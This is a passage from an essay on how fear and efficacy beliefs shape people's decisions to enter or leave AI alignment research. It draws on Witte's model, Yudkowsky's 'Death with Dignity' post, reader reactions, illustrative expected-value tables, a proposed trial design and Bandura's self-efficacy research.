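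Both surveys also miss the people who left, so they could make hopelessness look rarer and less harmful than it is. If 100 hopeful and 100 hopeless people joined the field, and 80 of the hopeful and 20 of the hopeless remained three years later, a survey would find that only 20% of the field was hopeless and that all of those people were still working. It would not show that half of the people who joined were hopeless or that four-fifths of them had left.

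To avoid this mistake, a fellowship could ask each new intake about the four beliefs in Witte's model, repeat the questions every year and keep contacting the people who leave.

### Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing, partly in jest, that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". The post is about the closest real example of the message that worries Witte most, one that combines extreme threat with almost no response efficacy. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve alignment, and he dismissed well-known research programmes one by one. Christiano's schemes had no chance of working in time, he wrote, and Chris Olah's attempts to understand the internal workings of neural networks would at best produce a warning that managers would ignore.

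Yudkowsky did not conclude that people should stop. He acknowledged that it is hard to feel motivated when doubling the chance of survival only takes it "from 0% to 0%", and proposed a different goal, which was to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He defined dignity using the odds of survival. If *p* is the probability that humanity survives:

dignity = log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The result is in bits, and doubling the odds always adds one bit. A project that raises the chance of survival from 0.001% to 0.002% adds about one bit of dignity, and so does one that raises it from 50% to 66.7%, although the increase is 0.001 percentage points in the first case and 16.7 in the second.

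Dignity rises whenever the chance of survival rises, so both measures rank projects with known effects in the same order, but measuring dignity changes how large a gain looks to the person making it. Researchers who look only at whether the world will be saved may see no sign that they have any control, as the earlier example of 2,000 researchers showed. Yudkowsky's measure gives them something they can increase even when the outcome looks fixed. The benefit is psychological, and readers who care only about surviving may not feel it.

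He also gave reasons to work that depend less on this change of goal. His picture of the future could be wrong in a way that makes the problem easier, and people would need to be ready to use the opportunity. He thought MIRI had been right to try because nobody could rule out that alignment would be easy until somebody tried. Both reasons allow the work a small chance of success, so even in this post he put response efficacy above zero.

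Yudkowsky said he had fought hardest when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, had burned himself out to some degree, and was now taking some time off and "trying a little less hard". Both the fear appeal theories and learned helplessness predict less effort as hope fades. But Yudkowsky presents his reduced effort as a sensible choice, arguing that effort changes the probability of survival most when the odds are near even. He also didn't avoid the subject, since he published *AGI Ruin* about two months later.

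### How readers responded

The post drew more than 500 comments, which fall roughly into despair, renewed effort and objection. The comments can't show how common each reaction was among readers, because those who found the post unbearable may have closed it without commenting. Many commenters had also known Yudkowsky's views for years.

In the post's final answer, Yudkowsky pretended that the whole thing was an April Fool's joke and invited readers who preferred a more comfortable view to keep it. According to a later comment, which Yudkowsky endorsed, only the title and this answer were jokes. Some readers may have decided that the whole post was a joke, which would have left them little reason to feel threatened.

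Several of the others were distressed. One said the post had brought them to tears. Another wrote that, for them, facing reality and not feeling terrible were "completely incompatible", and said they were going drinking. Jeffrey Ladish, who wrote one of the best-known replies, reported that a leading alignment researcher's motivation "had taken a hit" from Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail. This report is the most relevant to the field because it concerns someone already doing the work, but it is second-hand, and Ladish was unsure how large the effect was.

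Other readers became more determined to help. One had also been reading a report on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows, and thought the report's plan for using such a method was unworkable. They concluded that nobody had any idea what to do and decided to try to solve alignment. Another said the post had convinced them that they couldn't leave the problem to the experts. A 17-year-old who was about to choose a career asked how to join in.

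The theories do not obviously predict this, but low confidence in other people's work can make one's own seem more valuable. People who think the experts will solve alignment have little reason to help. Hearing that every current approach will fail may make them think that a new idea is badly needed. The post could therefore lower collective efficacy and still raise participative efficacy, though this should happen only in readers who believe that some untried approach might work and that they might find it.

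The plans were modest. The reader who had decided to try to solve alignment intended to spend four days seeing whether any progress was possible, and expected the work to remain a hobby because there were few suitable employers in Europe. Nobody followed up with these readers to find out what they did. In Gates's interviews, none of the researchers who later did something new had said they were interested, so what people say during a discussion may be a poor guide to what they do later.

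The objections were of several kinds:

- **The goal is uninspiring.** In one of the most prominent comments, a reader refused to aim for a dignified death, whatever the odds, because it felt like giving up and they would not fight as hard for it.
- **The message does harm.** Some readers thought the post would hurt people's mental health or put off outsiders without making anyone more productive.
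- **The odds are better than that.** One reader put the chance of success at about 30%.
- **There is another way to help.** One reader accepted that alignment research would probably fail, but gave a serious attempt at policy better than even odds of preventing a catastrophe.

The last of these readers had lost hope in one response and turned to another, and MIRI did something similar. In December 2020 it reported that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed", and by 2025 it was campaigning for a worldwide halt to AI development.

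One reader fits none of the three groups. This person agreed with much of Yudkowsky's pessimism, had no ideas for solving alignment and said, "I only cultivate my garden". When someone suggested courses and careers advice, the reader politely declined. The reader accepted the danger and saw nothing useful to do, but went on discussing the subject without apparent distress, as Carla would if the 1975 formula were right and Witte were wrong.

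### How people say they keep going

A year after the post, two members of the same online community updated *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022), a collection of advice that includes 14 entries on how to face the problem. Only two, by Zac Hatfield-Dodds and a writer called Justis, mainly argue that the outlook is better than readers may think. Hatfield-Dodds expects at least some of the field's work to help, and saying so is a direct attempt to raise response efficacy. Most of the others offer ways to carry on if the outlook is as bad as it seems.

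**Acting as if effort matters.** Rodriguez acts as if she is living in a future where her work makes a difference. She reasons that humanity is doomed in some possible futures whatever she does, and that in others there was never a problem, so her work matters only in the rest. This protects response efficacy by setting aside the cases in which it is zero. Greenberg adds that anyone certain of doom is overconfident, and that work can be worth doing without a high chance of success.

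Yudkowsky warns against a similar idea in his post. He thinks people who make a convenient assumption because otherwise "we're all dead anyway" will soon make a second and then a third. If the three are independent and each has a 10% chance of being true, these people are planning for a world with a 0.1% chance of existing. They may also miss real opportunities elsewhere. Rodriguez's version is safer because she uses it to decide whether to work at all, not to predict which plan will succeed. A researcher could use her reasoning to choose the career and still heed Yudkowsky's warning when choosing a project.

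In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish (2022) accepts Yudkowsky's strategy but finds its name depressing. In the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, a player who is losing badly works out which cards could still win the game (the "outs") and plays as if they will draw one. Ladish thinks this framing keeps people's attention on success without hiding how unlikely it is. Like Rodriguez's approach, it supports response efficacy.

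Commenters objected that card players know what is in the deck, whereas nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. Someone convinced that only one plan can work might do something reckless to carry it out, and ruin a better plan they hadn't thought of. Ladish replied that people who can't see an out should start by searching for one. He was very confident that the "dignity" framing was bad for him, but unsure how many others would prefer his own.

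Some of Greenberg's respondents said their anxiety fell once they began working on the problem, and a couple complained that he had given them no way to say that the work had improved their mental health. Greenberg links this to behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which patients list activities they used to enjoy, predict how much they will enjoy each one, try it and then rate it. They usually enjoy the activities more than they expected, and many feel better without first settling whether life has a point.

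Starting work could raise self-efficacy because people find out they can do it, and response efficacy if they get useful results. This fits the learned-helplessness experiments, in which real success helped more than encouragement. But people whose anxiety rose may have quit and so missed the survey, and those who stayed were reporting their earlier feelings from memory.

Relief is also a poor sign that the work is reducing the danger. In his post, Yudkowsky mentions the temptation to choose easy, irrelevant problems that give an illusion of progress. A researcher who spends a year on one of these may feel much calmer, and colleagues would see someone hard at work. But if the work mainly reduces the researcher's fear, it is closer to fear control than to danger control, and the researcher might not be able to tell the difference.

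**Judging oneself by effort.** Duncan Sabien recommends that people count it as a victory if they did their best with what they had. Like Yudkowsky's bits of dignity, this replaces an outcome the researcher can barely affect with one largely under their control, though it doesn't raise either kind of efficacy. It may not suit everyone, because a conscientious person can always imagine having done more. One of Greenberg's respondents wrote that, with unlimited need in the world, "no amount of work registers as enough".

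John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, writes that most people freak out when they first think seriously about alignment, but that someone who wants a challenge will see a worthy one. The second reaction depends on self-efficacy, because a hard problem excites only people who think they have some chance of making progress. This could explain why the same bleak essay attracts one gifted mathematician and repels another.

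A writer known as Tsvi urges people not to give up intellectual play to do only what seems useful for alignment. Greenberg notes that some people may work on alignment because it is a great intellectual challenge, or because they want to be good members of a community. None of these motives requires confidence that the work will succeed. They could keep someone like Carla in the field for decades, though she might drift towards problems that are more interesting than useful.

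Some people reduce their fear without denying the threat or changing their efficacy beliefs. The alignment researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, accepts that the future may well be terrible but sees no reason why anyone has to be miserable about it. Greenberg gives the example of a patient who accepts that they will probably die within a year and still does everything possible to survive. Witte's model doesn't obviously account for such people, because it treats reducing fear mainly as something people do by avoiding or rejecting the message.

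Fear can also help keep people working. Rodriguez says that fear and guilt have long motivated her, and that she had trouble believing she would do as much without them. When Greenberg asked her to imagine a dial that controlled how much fear she felt, she said she would turn it down a long way, but not to zero. Greenberg thinks fear prepares people for short bursts of drastic action but wears them out if it lasts for years. The therapists Rodriguez spoke to likewise described people who work in frantic sprints and then collapse.

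A strong belief in one's own importance can do similar harm. Rodriguez traces some of her guilt to the feeling that she might be one of the few people who could make a difference, which made every hour of rest seem like a failure. She now thinks it is more accurate to say that she is playing a part and that a few extra hours of work will not save the world. Telling students that the field desperately needs them may raise their participative efficacy and bring in more applicants, but some of those applicants may later find it hard to stop working.

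Rodriguez remembers her first reaction to existential risk as a kind of high more than fear, because she felt she had learned something important that few people took seriously and had a chance to do something about it. She also found the ideas as absorbing as good science fiction. Therapists told her that this reaction is common among their clients, and Greenberg thinks people are drawn to special knowledge, a sense of purpose and a community that shares both. Students who feel this excitement may be much more likely to join the field than those who feel only dread, so the people now in it may be a poor guide to how most newcomers react.

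## Disengagement as fear control or as reasonable judgement

The main objection to explaining disengagement as fear control is that a student who thinks alignment research cannot succeed has a good reason to do something else, even if they are not afraid. In Witte's model, fear leads to avoidance when response efficacy is low, but believing that the work would not help is also an ordinary reason to turn down a job. Carla, who is sure she could do the research but also sure it would not help, might turn down a fellowship out of panic or after calmly weighing her options.

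### When leaving is the better choice

Suppose Carla wants to save as many lives as she can, and thinks AI puts 8 billion at risk. She can estimate how many lives she would save by becoming an alignment researcher:

expected lives saved = P(research can succeed in time) × (cut in the chance of catastrophe from one more researcher, if it can) × lives at risk

She guesses that if the research can succeed, one more researcher cuts the chance of catastrophe by one in a million. That means saving an expected 8,000 lives, which she multiplies by the chance that the research can succeed. She thinks that working on AI policy would cut the chance of catastrophe by one in 10 million, saving an expected 800 lives. She could also stay in software and donate to a malaria charity, which she thinks would save 200 lives. All these numbers are invented.

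| Chance that research can succeed | Research | Policy | Software and donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 800 | 200 |
| 20% | 1,600 | 800 | 200 |
| 10% | 800 | 800 | 200 |
| 2% | 160 | 800 | 200 |

Carla thinks the danger is equally great in every row. As her confidence in research falls, policy work overtakes research at 10% and donating overtakes it at 2.5%. If she also thought policy work was hopeless, she would leave AI altogether, still believing that it might kill everyone. Rogers's 1975 formula multiplies beliefs in much the same way, so it describes a calm refusal well.

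Now suppose Carla starts to count future generations and decides that twice as many lives are at stake. The values of research and policy both double, so their order stays the same. The value of donating does not change, so in the bottom row research, now worth 320 lives, becomes the better choice of the two. A graver danger never makes working on AI look worse in this calculation, whereas in Witte's model it makes someone with low efficacy avoid the subject more.

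Researchers could use this difference to tell the two explanations apart, but they would have to raise the threat without lowering efficacy. Christiano's warning of a takeover within three years raises the threat but also lowers efficacy, because a student who needs two years of training would have only one year left to help.

A calm judgement can also be wrong. By his own account, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903. Carla's 2% could be just as mistaken, and a recruiter who thinks so should show her evidence instead of trying to soothe her.

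### What each explanation predicts

| What to check | Fear control | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the danger | Falls without any new argument | Changes only with the evidence |
| Reading | Avoids news about the danger | Keeps reading whatever could change the decision |
| View of the warning | Calls it manipulative or hysterical | Accepts it, or disputes particular claims |
| Next step | Does nothing about the danger | Moves to whatever seems more effective |
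| Reaction to a graver threat | Avoids the subject more | Is at least as willing to act |

MIRI's move from research to policy is one of the best-documented cases, and it fits the right-hand column of the table. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) still expected AI to cause human extinction. It had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, but the public and policymakers had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. It thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but wrote that "all other plans we know of seem even less likely to succeed". Carla makes the same comparison in the table, where an option with poor odds can win if the others are worse.

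One of the staff, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote. Thiergart thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run, and over the next one to three years expected more from influencing decision makers at AI companies than from regulation. Colleagues who broadly agree about a danger can disagree about what would reduce it without either side avoiding the danger out of fear.

The change has also lasted. According to a comment beneath a newsletter from MIRI (2024), its leaders no longer had enough hope in Agent Foundations, its theoretical research programme, to keep supporting it, though MIRI still sponsored some alignment research. Two years later, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) listed six new papers by its governance team and several media interviews. But MIRI's staff discuss AI risk for a living, and a student who closes an essay and joins a bank publishes no such account of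 the decision.

Under Witte's model, the move to policy would count as danger control, since MIRI is still trying to reduce the threat. Most fear appeal experiments would miss this kind of response because they record only the action the message recommends. If a bleak talk led ten would-be researchers to go into policy instead, the talk would appear to have backfired in a trial that counted only research applications.

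Witte's own examples make it even harder to distinguish fear control from reasonable judgement. Witte suggests that people living beside a nuclear reactor may control their fear by denying the danger, ignoring it or joining angry protests, but a protest might also close the reactor. Similarly, an observer could classify a student who leaves research to campaign against AI companies as controlling fear or as making a reasonable judgement. It would help to know whether the student had a reason to think the campaign would work, and whether they would drop it if it didn't.

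Reading habits can also be a misleading sign of denial. After the Chernobyl accident, a poll near two French nuclear power stations found that 11% of people wanted information about the risk of accidents, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public. Someone who has stopped reading about how AI might kill everyone, but still reads about possible solutions, is more like the 40% than like a person in denial. Someone who has carefully decided to become a doctor has less need to read about either. A better test of denial is whether people avoid information that could change their decision.

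Some people fit neither column. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short summary of Yudkowsky's post, observes that people who care about survival but see no decent chance of it will often do nothing, instead of whatever has the best chance. They might lie in bed depressed or spend a tech salary on short-term pleasures. Such a person may have judged the odds correctly but not acted on that judgement. More evidence would not help them much, though a small task with a deadline might.

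### Motivated reasoning

People can also engage in what psychologists call motivated reasoning, where they reach a conclusion because it suits them and then find respectable arguments for it. An engineer who has just had a lucrative offer from a bank may find it convenient to believe that alignment is hopeless, because that removes any duty to help. From outside this looks like reasonable judgement, because the engineer accepts the danger, cites *AGI Ruin* accurately and isn't visibly frightened.

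Motives can also favour optimism. Someone who has given ten years to a line of research has a strong motive to believe it will succeed, and so does a recruiter with places to fill. Research on helplessness suggests that "nobody could have solved this" is easier on self-esteem than "we weren't good enough", so a researcher whose project has failed also has a motive to believe that the whole field will fail. The motive doesn't make the belief false, but it is a reason to check the arguments with someone who doesn't share that motive.

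One check is whether people hold the alternative they choose to the same standard. If the engineer rejects research because one person can hardly make a difference, and then volunteers for a political campaign with millions of supporters, the stated reason can't be the whole reason. Another check is to ask people in advance what would change their minds. Carla might say she would reconsider if a method for detecting deception worked on models much larger than those it was developed on. If one did and she then raised her standard, her original reason was probably not the real one.

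### The missing trial

An experiment could separate these explanations better than arguments about individual cases. The organisers would recruit people who had just finished an introductory alignment course, record their beliefs about threat and efficacy, and send each of them one of four messages at random:

| | Little about efficacy | Strong efficacy message |
|---|---|---|
| **Mild account of the danger** | Group A | Group B |
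| **Severe account of the danger** | Group C | Group D |

They would then record everyone's applications for six months. The quantity of interest is the threat effect with an efficacy message minus the threat effect without one:

(D − B) − (C − A)

In the largest meta-analysis of health warnings, the two effects were 0.43 and 0.21, a difference of 0.22. If each of the four groups has *n* people and the outcome is measured in standard deviations, each group's average has a sampling variance of 1/*n*. The variances add up to 4/*n*, so the standard error of the difference is 2/√*n*.

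Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance (called 80% power) of detecting a real effect. To meet both standards, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

0.22 = 2.80 × 2/√*n*, so *n* = (5.60 / 0.22)² ≈ 650

The trial would therefore need about 650 people per group, or 2,600 in all, to test whether efficacy changes the effect of a threat. Detecting a single effect of 0.22 between two groups would take only 650 people in total.

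That is more people than the 2,210 who completed applications to MATS in summer 2026. No single fellowship could run the trial on its own applicants, who have also already decided to apply. Several course providers would have to work together. If they enrolled 500 graduates in each round of courses, recruitment would take six rounds.

Even 2,600 people may be too few, because the calculation assumes a graded score, whereas the trial records only whether each person applies. If willingness to apply follows a bell curve and about half of the participants apply, the trial would need roughly 1,000 people per group. If only 10% apply, it would need about 1,900 per group. The organisers could recover some of the lost precision by scoring how far each person gets, from opening an application form to submitting several.

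The true difference may also be smaller. Bigsby and Albarracín list an earlier meta-analysis, by de Hoog and colleagues, in which the interactions between threat and response efficacy ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 and none was statistically significant. To detect a difference of 0.10, the trial would need about 3,100 people per group. Course graduates have also heard the case for AI risk before, and a mild message will not make them forget it, so the contrast between the groups would be smaller.

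To separate fear control from judgement, the organisers would need to count applications for policy work as well as research, ask readers again how likely they think a catastrophe is, and record who opens a later email about the danger. The most important comparison is between groups A and C, who read little about efficacy, and particularly between members who doubted the research from the start. If the severe account makes these doubters apply less for both kinds of work, lower their estimates and leave the email unopened, that supports Witte. If they apply less for research but more for policy work, and their estimates don't change, judgement is the better explanation.

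Groups A and C would not show what happens when people are warned that the research will fail, because course graduates who read little about efficacy may still believe the research is promising. Adding two groups who read an honest pessimist's case against the research would bring the total to about 3,900 participants. The organisers could use real arguments on both sides, so that nobody reads an invented claim, and send everyone the full set of arguments after six months.

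Even a large trial of this kind would miss people too frightened to start or finish the course, which is a reason to test invitations as well.

### Raising efficacy truthfully

If alignment research has little chance of working, a message that persuades students otherwise misleads them. Suppose the true chance in Carla's example is 2%, and a recruiter persuades her that it is 50%. She then chooses research, worth 160 expected lives, over policy, worth 800, so her choice saves 640 fewer lives in expectation.

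*Appeal to fear in health care* describes the form of argument used in warnings: X is something to fear, so do Y to prevent X. "Smoking kills, so quit" and "vaccines cause autism, so don't vaccinate" both have this form, but only the first rests on true premises. Even if the danger is real, a recruiter's advice is bad if Y does not reduce it. People who write warnings tend to check their claims about the danger carefully, and they should check their claims about the remedy just as carefully.

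Recruiters can honestly raise self-efficacy more easily than response efficacy, because they can teach the skills that justify it. A student who learns to train a small model and find a fault in it has good reason to feel more capable. Honestly raising response efficacy requires better research, or better evidence about existing research.

In *Self-efficacy* (1977), the psychologist Albert Bandura, who developed the theory of that name, identified four sources of a person's belief that they can do a task. He considered success at the task itself the most influential. The others are watching people succeed, being encouraged, and interpreting one's bodily state, such as taking a racing heart as a sign of incompetence. Bandura drew partly on treatments for phobias, in which facing the feared thing changed behaviour substantially more than imagining it did.

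In the treatment Bandura recommends, a therapist demonstrates the feared activity, breaks it into small steps and does it alongside the patient, at first for short periods. In a later encyclopaedia article, also titled *Self-efficacy*, Bandura (1994) adds that the therapist then withdraws the help so that patients can see the success is their own. A mentor could likewise demonstrate one experiment, run a second with the student, and leave the student to run a third alone. The rat experiments suggest that the first success should involve some difficulty. The project should also be small enough to finish, because Bandura thinks failure does most damage early on, before people have any confidence.

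Watching others succeed helps students most when those people seem similar to them. A second-year student describing a month of failed experiments may do more for an audience of undergraduates than Geoffrey Hinton would. But one success story can mislead if the speaker doesn't mention how many applicants were turned away. An honest talk would give the acceptance rate and perhaps include someone who was rejected and found useful work elsewhere.

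Bandura advises measuring success by a person's own improvement rather than by victories over others, and warns against competitions in which many must fail so that a few can succeed. Selective fellowships are competitions of this kind. Organisers could soften the effect by telling rejected applicants what they did well and giving them a specific task to try next. They can also truthfully tell newcomers that experienced researchers often feel confused, which may stop newcomers from taking their own confusion as proof that they don't belong.

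Encouragement alone is weaker. Bandura writes that it is harder to build confidence by persuasion than to destroy it, and that disappointing results soon expose unrealistic praise. Experience corrects inflated self-efficacy, since a student who can't do the work will find out within months. But recruiters can't rely on experience to correct inflated response efficacy, because a recruit who wrongly believes the research will prevent a catastrophe could go on believing it until the catastrophe happens.

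However, Bandura argues that difficult achievements require more confidence than the facts support, and that realists tend to give up early or never begin. Twenty-two publishers rejected James Joyce's *Dubliners*, and Decca turned down the Beatles. On this view, a student with a 5% chance of making a useful discovery may need to overestimate that chance to keep going for five years.

The examples are weak evidence because they leave out the confident novelists whom publishers were right to reject. Bandura also limits the argument to cases where people risk only their own time, effort and expendable resources, and asks for accurate self-assessment where mistakes could injure people. Alignment research includes both kinds of case. An over-confident student may lose a year to a failed project, but an over-confident researcher who declares an unsafe system safe endangers everyone. A recruiter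 who deliberately makes someone hopeful is also in a different position from a person who is hopeful about themselves, because the recruiter is risking five years of someone else's time.

### Is it wrong to frighten people?

Efficacy messages usually accompany a warning, and public health researchers have long argued about whether frightening people is ethical. Chapman (2018), in *Is it unethical to use fear in public health campaigns*, answers five common objections: that such campaigns don't work, blame victims, stigmatise the sick, ignore the obstacles people face, and upset them. Chapman is most critical of the last objection, and describes keeping life-changing information from people because it upsets some of them as "a perverse ethics". By the same reasoning, if AI may kill everyone, students choosing a career have a claim to be told.

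Chapman's reply about obstacles applies less well to recruiting alignment researchers. He argues that people in hard circumstances can still change, and notes that in many countries only a minority of the poorest group now smoke. But if a recruiter tells 1,000 students that the world depends on alignment research, and there are jobs for only five of them, the other 995 will be left afraid and without a job in the field.

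In *Fear appeals in social marketing*, Hastings, Stead and Webb (2004) list chronic anxiety among the people most at risk as a possible harm. They also worry that campaigns widen inequality, because better-off people are more able to respond. For example, a student who supports a family can't afford an unpaid year of retraining the way a student with savings can. Speakers could reduce both problems by suggesting actions most of the audience can take, such as writing to a representative or taking a free course, and by saying frankly that research posts are scarce.

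Using fear can also make people trust the speaker less. *In Public Health's Response to Covid, Fear Tactics Are a Misstep* (Fairchild and Bayer, 2021) warns that even ethically justified fear tactics could look like more political manipulation, and recommends communicating the science consistently and credibly. AI researchers who already suspect that safety advocates are recruiting for a cause may see fear tactics the same way.

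The philosopher Ami Harbin distinguishes between using fear to orient people and using it to disorient them, and argues that a moral assessment has to consider what disorientation does to them. A warning that ends with a realistic next step seems closer to orienting students, while one that only convinces them that their plans are pointless is closer to disorienting them, even if every sentence in it is true.

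### The case for blunt pessimism

Pessimists still have good reason to speak openly. If they are right, students need to hear it to choose well, as Carla does when the true chance is 2%. A field that hid its doubts would fill up with people working on the wrong thing, and would later have trouble convincing anyone that a real breakthrough had occurred. MIRI treats candour as a good default partly for this reason and partly because it wants policymakers to understand how bad it thinks the situation is.

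Blunt warnings may also frighten people less than advocates expect. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote an article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, and it was the magazine's most-read page for a week. MIRI was surprised by how reasonable the public's reactions were. Nothing in its account suggests that people were too scared to listen, though the account is MIRI's own impression and is more relevant to support for a halt than to careers in research.

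Mistaken pessimism does harm. If the true chance of success in Carla's example is 50% and a pessimist persuades her that it is 2%, she goes into policy and gives up 3,200 expected lives, five times the loss the over-optimistic recruiter caused. These numbers are invented, and different ones would reverse the result. But a discouraging claim still needs as much evidence as an encouraging one, because being gloomy doesn't make it cautious.

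Pessimists can be blunt about their own view and still report that others disagree. In autumn 2023, most MIRI researchers expected artificial general intelligence within ten years, but one expected it to take 52 years. An honest invitation to a course might read: "Some experts think this research will almost certainly fail, and others think it has a fair chance. We don't know who is right. Here is an experiment you can run in two weekends, and here is what people do if they decide that policy matters more." The invitation would still have succeeded if a student read it, declined and went into policy.
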